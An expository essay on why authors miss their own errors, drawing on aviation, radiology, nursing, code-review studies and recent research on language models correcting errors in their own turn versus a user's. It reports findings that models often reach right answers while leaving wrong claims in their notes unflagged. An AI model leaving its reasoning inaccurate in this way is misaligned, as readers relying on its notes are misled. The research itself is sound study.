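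Some corrections are even quicker. In experiments where people have to respond quickly with one arm or the other, the muscles of the wrong arm sometimes tense slightly before the person responds with the correct one. Blavier and colleagues report that people made about ten times as many of these "error sketches" as actual errors, and corrected all of the sketches in time. An observer counting only wrong responses would miss most of this checking.

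For some time after an error of action, people's memory of what they did can help them catch it. Saward (2017), in *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*, studied naval engineers who realised after finishing a job that they had made an error. An engineer might suddenly remember leaving a tool in an engine bay or failing to replace an oil filler cap. Deliberately reviewing past work seemed most effective within two hours of the error, while the engineer was still in the same surroundings.

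This is the opposite of the common advice to put a draft aside until the memory of it fades. The engineers needed their memory because the evidence of the error was inside a closed engine bay, and their best clue was what they could recall doing. But Saward's records, like diaries of errors, leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

### Outside observers in aviation and radiology

In research on pilots, Doireau, Wioland and Amalberti found that people watching from outside the action detected only about 30% of errors. According to Blavier and colleagues, the observers did better if they were experts, if they were watching as the error happened, and if it was a mistake instead of a slip. This fits the tea example, since an expert can spot a bad plan by watching someone carry it out, but a slip may look like a good action.

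Blavier and colleagues also cite a finding from the same research that people corrected 90% of the errors they detected themselves. This figure leaves out the errors they did not notice, so comparing it with the 30% cannot show that pilots are three times as good as observers at finding errors.

Alexander looked at who detects errors on real flights, using 245 reports that airline crews had filed with a confidential incident database in the United States. In one of them, a captain correctly understood an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000 into the aircraft's equipment. For most of the incidents, Alexander could establish who had noticed the error first:

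| Type of error | Pilot who made it | Other crew member | Air traffic control | Other ground staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 14% | 26% | 60% | 0% |
| Lapses (forgotten actions) | 26% | 16% | 52% | 6% |
| Mistakes | 19% | 22% | 56% | 3% |

The differences between the three types of error were not statistically significant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people catch their own slips but not their own mistakes, because the slips in the table are mainly those that pilots failed to catch. A pilot who types 3,000, notices it and corrects it to 8,000 has nothing to report. Only a fifth of the reported errors were slips, and Alexander suspected that pilots had corrected most of their slips before anything unsafe happened.

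The same selection explains much of the controllers' apparent success. Crews have more reason to report an incident when the aircraft has visibly left its assigned altitude or course, which is what controllers watch for. But controllers also benefit from having a different source of information. The other pilot can see the same 3,000 on the same display, whereas the controller compares the aircraft's actual altitude with the instruction.

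Contrary to the usual expectation, pilots detected half of their own knowledge-based errors, which come from not understanding an unfamiliar situation, but only 19% of their errors in routine actions. The 50% figure is uncertain because there were only 24 knowledge-based errors. One possible reason for the difference is that an aircraft, like a database, gives feedback when someone acts on a wrong belief. In one case, a captain did not know that the automatic thrust control would switch itself off, so the aircraft flew too fast.

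Radiology makes it easier to compare readers, because a scan stays the same and a second person can look at it later. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises a 1993 study of patients with breast cancers too small to feel. Radiologists who reviewed the patients' earlier mammograms identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know about the later diagnosis, and in 75% when they did.

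If the blind readers' findings were all among those visible with hindsight, they found just over half of what was visible. Fresh readers were clearly useful, but they missed many of the same cancers. This is also why a colleague who already knows the outcome should be slow to call an error obvious. Some of the extra findings made with hindsight may be false alarms, since a radiologist who knows where a cancer appeared is more likely to see something suspicious there.

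Other studies use second readers who know more than the first. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 scan reports by trainee doctors. In 5.6% of cases the difference was serious enough to affect treatment. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers four studies of second opinions from brain imaging specialists, and two of the four found a benefit.

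Consultants, unlike the equals in the model, are probably right in well over half of their disagreements with trainees, so the figures can't be used to measure how much a second reader helps just by being a different person. In a cleaner comparison, each radiologist rereads a mix of their own old scans and a colleague's without knowing whose are whose.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to get independent checks by having several teams write the same program separately. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Nobody needed to know at the time which program was wrong, because the aircraft could land safely using backup procedures. But the comparison could not reveal an error that made both programs give the same wrong output.

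Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how often separately written programs fail on the same tests. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work among themselves. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

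Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than average. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine failed all of the same ones. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed the same test even once.

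Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared faults to the same gaps in understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Those four programs each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but their failures coincided on only eight tests, so programs based on the same wrong belief can fail on different tests.

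About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Programmers may also have found most of their individual faults during testing, so that shared faults made up a larger proportion of those in the finished programs than in the first drafts.

In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so sharing a teacher does not seem to be the main explanation for these faults. A difficult problem can mislead people who have never met, so a checker from another department may not be independent.

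A second program can still be useful despite this result. Judging from Knight and Leveson's tables, about 80% of the individual failures occurred on tests that all 26 other programs passed, although one unreliable program accounts for half of all failures. Programs that failed the same test may also have given different wrong outputs, since each produced 241 results per test and a single wrong one counted as a failure. Comparing the outputs would have exposed some of those errors. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

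Language models have since made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments that produce many versions from one specification. These experiments will have the same difficulty if the models share errors.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse therefore seems to have prevented 29% of the errors that got past one nurse. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

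The evidence since then is mixed. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* mentions an American randomised trial in which doses that staff had double-checked were less likely to involve an error. But *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the studies in the review did not define an independent check or examine whether nurses carried one out.

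That omission makes the results hard to interpret, because nurses use "double-check" for different practices. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes a range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation. In an independent check, the second nurse might read the prescription and work out the dose alone before comparing answers. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "Five milligrams, all right?" The second nurse then expects to see five milligrams, much as an author expects to see "from".

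Staff sometimes skip most of the check. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid in a room with eight deliberate hazards. They found or avoided a median of six hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the step they completed most often.

A second checker can also make the first one less careful, because each may rely on the other. Suppose a nurse working alone catches 70% of wrong doses. Two equally careful nurses checking independently would together miss only 9%. But if each relaxed and caught only 45%, they would together miss about 30%, as many as one careful nurse working alone.

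Nurses can also miss an error because the record they check against contains it. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander reviews, an observer found 93 errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. The nurses worked from medication cards and did not go back to the doctors' original orders. If someone had copied a dose wrongly onto a card, a nurse could have followed the card exactly and still given the wrong dose, and a second nurse checking against the same card would have approved it.

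Hospitals can correct much of this by having the second nurse calculate the dose from the original order before hearing the first nurse's answer. This will catch a misplaced decimal point, but not the wrong formula for a patient with kidney problems if both nurses learned the same one.

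## What code review shows about authors and second readers

Programmers check their own code and each other's, and some have kept detailed records of the errors they found. These errors, called bugs or defects, include slips such as typing the wrong variable name and mistakes such as choosing a method that can't work. The records show roughly how many errors authors find alone and how many their colleagues find afterwards, but the two sets of figures mostly come from different projects.

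### Ways of checking a program

In a personal review, programmers read through their own code before anyone else sees it. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, recommend using a checklist of errors the programmer has made before and going through the whole program once for each item. They also suggest taking a break of between an hour and a day before the review. Programmers who review too soon may see what they expect to see, and those who wait too long may forget what they meant.

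Formal inspection takes more people. Michael Fagan published an influential version in 1976, based on practice at IBM. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) breaks it down into six steps. An organiser picks a team of up to four people, the author explains the background, and the reviewers read the code separately. The team then meets, and one member paraphrases the code aloud while the others look for errors. The author then fixes the errors, and the person who ran the meeting checks the fixes. The author's explanation saves the reviewers time, but it could also pass on a false belief, as when a control-room crew explains its diagnosis to a newcomer.

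Many teams now use a lighter process than formal inspection, in which a programmer proposes a change, colleagues comment on it online, and the programmer merges it into the shared code once they approve. Shimagaki, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) point out that this kind of review, unlike formal inspection, does not impose minimum quality criteria. "Reviewed" can therefore mean anything from a careful reading to a glance, much as "double-checked" can in a hospital.

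Some authors show a colleague the changes on their own screen. Jason Cohen warns in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* that these authors easily leave something out. After the review, they look at the list of files they have just submitted and find one they had forgotten changing. The colleague had no chance to catch an error in that file.

### Egoless programming

The idea that authors judge their own code poorly goes back at least to Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). The computer scientist Alex Groce quotes a passage in which Weinberg argues that programmers who see a program as an extension of their ego will try to prove it correct rather than find all its errors, and will overlook errors that would be "monstrous to another eye". Weinberg drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable with conflicting beliefs,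 such as "I am a good programmer" and "my program is full of errors", and look for ways to drop one of them. *RISE*, a page of extracts from the book, includes Weinberg's remark that there is almost no limit to what people can overlook when they would rather not find it.

Weinberg's remedy, egoless programming, was to have colleagues read each other's programs often. Johanna Rothman, describing it on a page about the book's *Silver Anniversary Edition*, says that everyone looks for defects, including the author. People expect to produce errors as authors and to find them as reviewers. This addresses both pride and low expectations, because a programmer who thinks errors are normal has less to lose by finding one and more reason to look.

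Groce admires the book but describes its evidence as anecdotes and "(semi-)experiments" that illustrate Weinberg's opinions. He counts modern code review among the practices that reward egoless behaviour or make egotistical behaviour riskier. But even if code review works, that doesn't show that Weinberg was right about ego, because a second programmer who knows different things could find errors that even a humble author had missed.

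### What authors find alone

Detailed figures on programmers' reviews of their own work come from courses in the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log each defect and when they introduced and removed it. Vallespir and Nichols analysed the logs of 92 software engineers who took these courses between 2005 and 2010. They used only the last three of eight exercises, by which time the engineers had learned the whole method.

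The engineers designed each program, reviewed the design, wrote the code and reviewed that too. Only then did they compile the program, which means translating it into a form the computer can run and exposes errors such as missing brackets. Finally they ran unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The average engineer found defects at these stages:

| Defects introduced during | Design review | Coding | Code review | Compiling | Unit testing |
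|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 53.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| Coding | – | – | 62.0% | 16.6% | 21.4% |

When they reviewed their own work, the engineers caught 53% of the design defects and 62% of the coding defects at the first opportunity. These percentages may overstate how well they found their own errors, because they leave out every defect that was still in the program after unit testing.

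Vallespir and Nichols assume that unit testing finds half the defects that reach it, which lowers the two figures to 42.5% and 51.1%. They also cite industry data from Capers Jones in which unit testing finds only about 30%. At that rate, the engineers' reviews would have caught about 33% of design defects and 41% of coding defects. These figures are plausible because students on the course often ran only the minimum tests.

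The engineers also kept the records themselves. Vallespir and Nichols left out two people who had logged no defects in three programs, but others may have logged only some of theirs. The method counts a defect only if it survives the stage in which the engineer introduced it, so the logs omit wrong lines that engineers noticed and retyped while still coding. However, the counts for code reviews include simple errors that the compiler would have caught a few minutes later. The published percentages give no false alarm rate, so they can't show how well the engineers told good code from bad.

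The table also shows that about 37% of the engineers' design defects survived both the design review and the coding. When the engineers then reviewed their code, they caught 24% of the remaining design defects (8.9 out of 37.1), less than half the share that the design review had caught. The remaining defects were probably harder to find. A code review also concentrates on coding errors, and Vallespir and Nichols note that design defects are more likely to escape it. In addition, an engineer who based the design on a false assumption would have little chance of noticing it while checking that the code matched the design.

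These figures aren't directly comparable with Boehm and Basili's estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, cited in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009). The comparison would make authors about as good as their colleagues at finding errors, but colleagues usually see the code after its author has compiled it, tried it out and fixed the obvious errors. If colleagues caught the same share of what was left, they would probably be better at finding errors than the author. The two figures also come from different kinds of review, and researchers disagree about what counts as a defect.

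### How much another reviewer adds

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) measured how much difference the number of reviewers makes. The researchers followed a team of professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned teams of one, two or four reviewers, plus the author, to 88 inspections. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and had two teams inspect some of the code separately.

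Pairs of reviewers found more defects than single reviewers and as many as groups of four. Only seven inspections relied on a single reviewer in a single session, because the researchers had promised to drop any arrangement that put the product at risk. Two reviewers in separate sessions did as well as two in the same session, which suggests that having a second reader mattered more than discussion between the two.

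The reviewers rarely found the same defects. Porter and colleagues considered using Pólya's formula, which estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but decided against it partly because the lists often had nothing in common. The formula divides by the number of shared defects, so it can't give an estimate when there are none.

Reviewers who each find only a small share of the defects can be expected to overlap little even if they all have the same knowledge, so the small overlap doesn't necessarily show that different programmers notice very different things. Each piece of code was only about 300 lines long, and a typical inspection found three or four defects. If a piece contained ten equally conspicuous defects and two reviewers each found two of them at random, they would have no defect in common 62% of the time.

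The lack of overlap makes the result for larger teams more puzzling, since four reviewers should then find nearly twice as many defects as two. Porter and colleagues point to the meetings, where larger teams dismissed a larger share of the suspected defects, possibly including some real ones. Reviewers on larger teams don't seem to have left the work to each other, because individual reviewers found about as many defects while preparing for the meeting on teams of four as on teams of two. The result could also be due to chance, because only 13 inspections had four reviewers and some pieces of code contained many more defects than others.

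In every inspection, at least one reviewer joined the author. The experiment therefore shows how much a second reviewer adds to the first, but not how much the first adds beyond what the author would find by checking alone for the same amount of time.

### What reviewers comment on

Most of the issues that the Lucent reviewers recorded at meetings would not have made the program malfunction. Of these issues, 18% were true defects, 60% led only to changes in readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. Porter and colleagues classified the issues using the code authors' repair forms and interviews, so if an author wrongly dismissed a real defect, it could have been counted as a false alarm.

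Mäntylä and Lassenius found much the same pattern. They observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected defect lists from student reviews of 23 pieces of Java code. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the defects in the company reviews and 85% of those in the student reviews did not affect the program's visible behavior. The Lucent figures also give 77% when calculated this way (60 of 78).

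These other defects, which included uninformative names, missing explanations and misplaced code, still matter. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment comparing two programs that did the same thing. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the badly structured one and 36% longer to fix errors in it.

A colleague can notice unclear names more easily than the author, who already knows what each name refers to. But counting a colleague's comments would overstate how many errors the author overlooked. Porter and colleagues attribute most readability issues to disagreements among reviewers about style, and an author who prefers a different style hasn't missed an error. In both companies, authors had also compiled or briefly tested their code before handing it over, which would have removed some errors that affect how a program runs and left a larger share of comments about other things.

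### When authors explain their changes

Authors may find more of their own errors when they have to explain the code to someone else. In a study at Cisco Systems that finished in 2006, 50 developers used an online tool to review every change to a conferencing product, completing 2,500 reviews over ten months. In about 15% of these, the author had added notes for the reviewers before the review began. Reviewers found "barely any defects" in the annotated changes, according to an account on the software site CM Crossroads.

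The study came from Smart Bear, which made the tool and so had a commercial interest in showing that notes made in it were useful. Jason Cohen, who wrote about the results in his book, founded the company, according to an interview with him in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

Smart Bear considered two explanations. Authors might have found and fixed errors while going back over their code to write the notes. Or the notes might have steered reviewers' attention. If an author notes that a line calls a certain function, a reviewer may confirm that it does without asking whether it should. A nurse who hears "Five milligrams, all right?" could be steered in a similar way.

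To decide between these explanations, Smart Bear examined a random sample of 300 of the annotated reviews (about 375, or 15% of 2,500). In many of them, reviewers had argued with the notes or thought about effects on other parts of the code. Smart Bear concluded that authors had fixed the errors before review. But this evidence shows only that the notes hadn't stopped reviewers from thinking, and reviewers might still have found more defects without them.

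Conley (2010), in *Research Proposal #1*, objected that the evidence suffered from selection bias and did not come from a controlled experiment. For example, careful programmers may be more likely to write notes and also make fewer errors, in which case the notes themselves might have no effect. Conley also wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which the study did not report. Commenting on the Cisco chapter, he observed that defects per line varied widely in reviews without notes but not in those with them, and he leaned towards the idea that notes steer reviewers. Either of Smart Bear's explanations could produce that pattern, and so could a difference between careful and careless authors.

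Conley proposed planting bugs in a change and giving only some reviewers the author's notes. He thought that if reviewers found as many bugs with the notes as without them, this would be conclusive evidence for Cohen's view. That result would count strongly against the idea that notes steer reviewers, but it wouldn't show that writing notes helps authors. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some authors to annotate their changes and others to spend the same time rereading silently, then compare how many errors each group fixes in that time.

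Some evidence suggests that explaining code helps authors find their own mistakes. Conley searched several open-source projects for changes on which the author had been the first to comment. He found only a few, but in some of them the author had commented to report a mistake they had just noticed. Cohen's book also reports that authors often spot their own defects during a formal inspection, when a colleague describes the code aloud. The author hears what the code appears to do and can compare it with what they intended. Neither observation shows how many errors authors find this way.

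### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have had programmers check both their own code and other people's for a known set of defects. Four experiments on students debugging LISP programs come fairly close. Most of the students' errors were slips, which they could usually correct once they had found the faulty line. Finding that line was the hard part, and the students used different search strategies in their own programs than in other students' programs.

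Once the students had chosen a line to examine, their search strategy had little effect on how well they judged whether it was correct. So if programmers are better at finding bugs in others' code than in their own, the reason may have more to do with where they look than with how they judge what they see. But someone debugging already knows the program is wrong, while a reviewer has to decide whether it contains a mistake.

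Without a direct comparison, records from real projects can't isolate the effect of authorship. A colleague's review is also a second pass, and the author might have found some of the same errors by rereading the code. The colleague may have more experience with that part of the program or spend more time reviewing it. Time seems to matter a good deal. In the Cisco study, reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, although they may have read faster when the code looked simple.

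Mäntylä and Lassenius's student reviews had some features of a better test. All the students had written their own version of the assigned code, and each group then reviewed one version by one of its own members and one by a member of another group. But the researchers set out to classify defects, not to compare how well authors and outsiders found them.

A similar course could provide the comparison. Students would solve the same problem, then check their own solution and a classmate's in random order, with the same time for each. Extensive testing afterwards would reveal most of the errors that affect how the programs run, and both the author and a classmate would have looked for each one. Having just solved the problem themselves, the classmates would know it unusually well and might share some of the author's misunderstandings. Adding reviewers who had not attempted the problem would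 help show how much this matters.

### Reviewing code that a model wrote

Someone who asks a language model for code and then reviews it is partly an author and partly an outsider. The programmer knows the code's purpose, which should make it easier to notice when the code does something other than what was intended. Because the programmer did not type the code, they should also be less likely to overlook slips by reading from memory.

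Checking code against the request will not help if the request itself was wrong. A programmer who believes that a 20% increase reverses a 20% discount may ask for code that restores prices that way, and code that does so will look right.

Some programmers may feel responsible for code that a model wrote for them and defend it as their own, while others may distrust it because a model wrote it. Researchers could test this by giving programmers the same faulty code and telling some that a model wrote it for them and others that it wrote it for a colleague. Both groups would need to understand the code's purpose equally well. Otherwise, the programmers who thought the code was theirs might find more errors because they understood the request better, even if they were also more lenient.

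*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs found by coding agents, which are models that carry out software tasks on their own, with the bugs human maintainers fixed. The bugs maintainers fixed more often involved visible failures or a mismatch between the program's behaviour and its description, while the agents more often found faulty logic that made the program behave in subtly wrong ways. If people also focus on visible failures when they review code, a programmer who runs a model's code and sees a plausible result may stop checking too soon.

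## Language models correcting the same error in their own turn and in a user's

Experimenters had to deceive people to make them judge their own argument as a stranger's, but with a language model, researchers only need to edit the conversation.

A chat model continues a text that contains the conversation so far, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. After the marker that opens its own turn, the model adds a word or part of a word at a time until it produces the marker that ends the turn. Normally each turn contains only that speaker's words, but a researcher with access to the raw text can write a sentence into either speaker's turn. If the sentence is in the model's turn, the model continues as if it had written the sentence itself.

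*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presented the same error in the model's own turn and in the user's. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes, and the answer given was 3. When this answer was in the model's turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it, but when it was in the user's turn, the model replied that the answer was 2 and suggested checking with a calculator or counting blocks.

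Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to correct an error in its own turn that it corrects when a user presents it. This differs from the bias blind spot in people, which concerns how biased they think they are.

### Measuring the gap

The benchmark, which Tsui has revised since 2025, contains three sets of questions. The easiest has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. The second has 1,313 school maths problems. GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into each worked solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. The third has 448 harder maths problems, with faulty solutions that a language model made in its own attempts.

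Tsui tested 14 open models, whose weights anyone can download, released between mid-2024 and spring 2025. None of them used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Tsui measured how often each model still reached the right final answer, and calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

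For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on corrections reached the right answer to 61.9% of the trivial questions when the error was in its own turn and 67.8% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.619/0.678, or about 0.09. The standard version scored 13.6% and 79.7%, a blind spot of 0.83.

Across the 14 models and three sets of questions, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These were the average accuracies, including a condition in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn:

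| Questions | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off recovered from 0.4%. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% across four of the models on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects.

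The blind spot is calculated as a ratio, so it can be large even when the difference between the scores is modest. On the harder maths problems, the standard Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.1% when the error was in the user's turn and 2.0% when it was in its own, a difference of 16 points but a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from May 2025, had a smaller blind spot of 57% on the trivial questions, but its scores of 99.7% and 42.7% were 57 points apart. Its average blind spot across all three sets was 41.4%.

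### What a right final answer can show

Part of the gap may arise because a model has to reply to a user's turn but can stop after its own, which already answers the question. In replying to the user, it may solve the problem from the beginning and reach the right answer without noticing the error.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the false alarm rate, which is how often a model objects to something correct, can't be measured. A model that objected to everything a user wrote would do very well on errors in the user's turn. The results therefore can't show whether models are better at telling right from wrong in a user's turn (higher sensitivity) or only more likely to object there, whether or not there is an error (a lower criterion).

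Tsui argues that models' high accuracy when the error is in the user's turn at least rules out ignorance as the reason they fail to correct the same error in their own. This is convincing for any problem, such as 1 + 1, that a model solves when the error is the user's. Tsui inserted the errors instead of collecting the models' own because a model that gets a problem wrong by itself may not know how to solve it.

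### Errors the models really made

Inserted errors have the same drawback here as in proofreading experiments, where an author may notice a planted error because they never wrote it. Models may also be able to tell inserted text from their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that chat models recognise and react to their own generations. In one experiment, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B that they might have written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to judge whether they had. If models can tell the difference, an inserted "The answer is 3" isn't quite the same as the model's own answer of 3.

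Tsui also took errors that three small models had made on their own and put them in a user's turn. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 9.9% of its own errors in a collection of maths problems, compared with 65.2% of the inserted errors in the school maths set. Harder problems explain some of that difference, but the 9.9% rose only to 12.4% when Tsui left out the two hardest groups.

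Tsui selected only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so the models' accuracy in their own turn was necessarily zero. Tsui did not apply the blind spot formula because it would give 100% for any such set of errors, however few the models caught in the user's turn.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That bound may be too high, since a model that tries a problem a second time will sometimes get it right by luck. Asking the same question again without showing the wrong answer would show how often this happens.

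The other 90% or so fit the idea that people miss mistakes because they check with the knowledge that produced them. Moving an error to the user's turn doesn't give a model the arithmetic knowledge it lacked. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. As a related explanation, it proposes that stronger models avoid shallow, easily fixed errors, so the errors they do make are harder to correct.

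The 64.5% figure therefore measures what happens to errors that a model could mostly have corrected, and does not show how many of its everyday errors would disappear if someone pasted its answers into a user's message.

### Separating the speaker from the position

When Tsui moved an error from the model's turn to the user's, the error's position in the conversation also changed. Instead of coming in the middle or at the end of a reply, it came before a marker that opened a new one. Tsui therefore makes claims only about the model's role in the conversation, not about whether the model regards itself as the author.

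Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to separate the two. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the notes a model writes while working on a problem, and kept only the problems where the model didn't correct it unprompted. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the others, they first repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's "memory". They counted a trial as a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

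The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label produced significantly more corrections than the audit request alone. The best label in each of those 10 raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, whoever seems to be speaking. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B audit notes that repeated the claim at the end, still as the model's own. The model corrected the claim in 23.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% without the repetition. When the second copy was instead presented as a memory entry, in the same place, the model corrected the claim in 70.0% of cases. The researchers attribute the 46.7-point difference between the two repeated versions to the speaker alone.

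Another of their controls makes that doubtful. When they kept the memory entry in the system's voice but replaced the label "memory" with a nonsense word, Qwen2.5-72B corrected only 30.0% of the claims. It corrected 33.3% when the claims were in square brackets with no speaker label. For this model, most of the effect seems to have come from the word "memory", which may suggest a stored record that could be out of date. Attributing a claim to an outside source did not always lead to more corrections either. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 60% of the arithmetic claims when they came from a user but 3.3% when they came from a calculator.

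The models' final answers changed much less. Qwen2.5-72B reached the right final answer in 76.7% of cases even when auditing its own notes, and no outside label improved this significantly. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 70% of cases without once identifying the wrong claim. Both models had often recalculated the result without pointing out the error. So a model that doesn't mention an error may still reach the right answer, but anyone who reads its notes will find the wrong claim unchallenged.

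People find more errors when they expect more, but a general warning did not help Qwen2.5-72B. When Chen and colleagues warned the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it corrected 3.3% of the claims, fewer than when they only asked for an audit. Instructions about a particular source had a much larger effect. The model normally adopted a false claim from the memory entry 3.3% of the time, but 70% of the time when the researchers told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

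### Few corrections to learn from

Developers turn a general language model into a chat model partly by training it on examples of good answers. People who write these examples polish them, and people who rate answers prefer ones without mistakes. Tsui suggests that the training data therefore contains many replies that correct a user, but hardly any in which the speaker corrects an error of their own.

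Tsui tested this by counting words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", in several training datasets. In five collections of ordinary answers, the median example contained none. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Those examples are also much longer, so they have more room for such words, and "however" often introduces something other than a correction. The counts are suggestive, but changing the training gives stronger evidence.

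Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced the model's average blind spot by 76.0%. It became better at recovering from errors in maths problems even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so it had probably learned a habit of reconsidering what it had written.

Some of the 76.0% comes from a drop in accuracy when the error was in the user's turn. On the trivial questions, the extra training raised accuracy with the error in the model's own turn from 13.6% to 61.9%, but lowered it from 79.7% to 67.8% with the error in the user's. If accuracy with the error in the user's turn had stayed at 79.7%, the blind spot would have fallen from 83% to 22% instead of 9%, which is still a large improvement.

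Learning to recover from inserted errors may not help a model correct its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models did not get significantly better even at simple tasks, and when they did catch an error of their own, they often repeated it. The researchers attribute this to differences between artificial errors and the ones models make. Tsui's training examples may have worked better because they came from reasoning models rather than from inserted errors, but Tsui measured the improvement on inserted errors.

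### An internal direction and the word "Wait"

A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two is the direction in which the activations change when the speaker changes. Tsui then left the error in the model's turn and shifted the activations along this direction, towards the values expected in the user's turn.

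This made two small models from 2024 correct more errors. At a moderate strength, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. These gains closed about 38% and 18%, respectively, of the gap between each model's accuracy with the error in its own turn and with the error in the user's turn. A stronger shift raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 60.8% but made Llama-3.1-8B worse on the trivial questions.

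The experiment shows that the models' internal signal for the speaker affects whether they correct an error, but not that they treat the error more leniently because it is theirs. At the stronger setting, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new turn before it corrected the error, as if a user had just finished speaking. The direction may therefore represent "time to reply" as much as "someone else wrote this".

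Adding "Wait" worked better than shifting the activations and needed no access to the model's internals. It reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the maths problems. In ordinary text, a sentence beginning with "Wait" usually goes on to question what came before, so a model continuing the text will tend to do the same.

Adding "Wait" seems to work through a largely separate mechanism. It moved the activations by an average of only 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, on the scale where Tsui's shifts had strengths from 1 to 5. A model can therefore start correcting an error while its internal signal still marks the text as its own.

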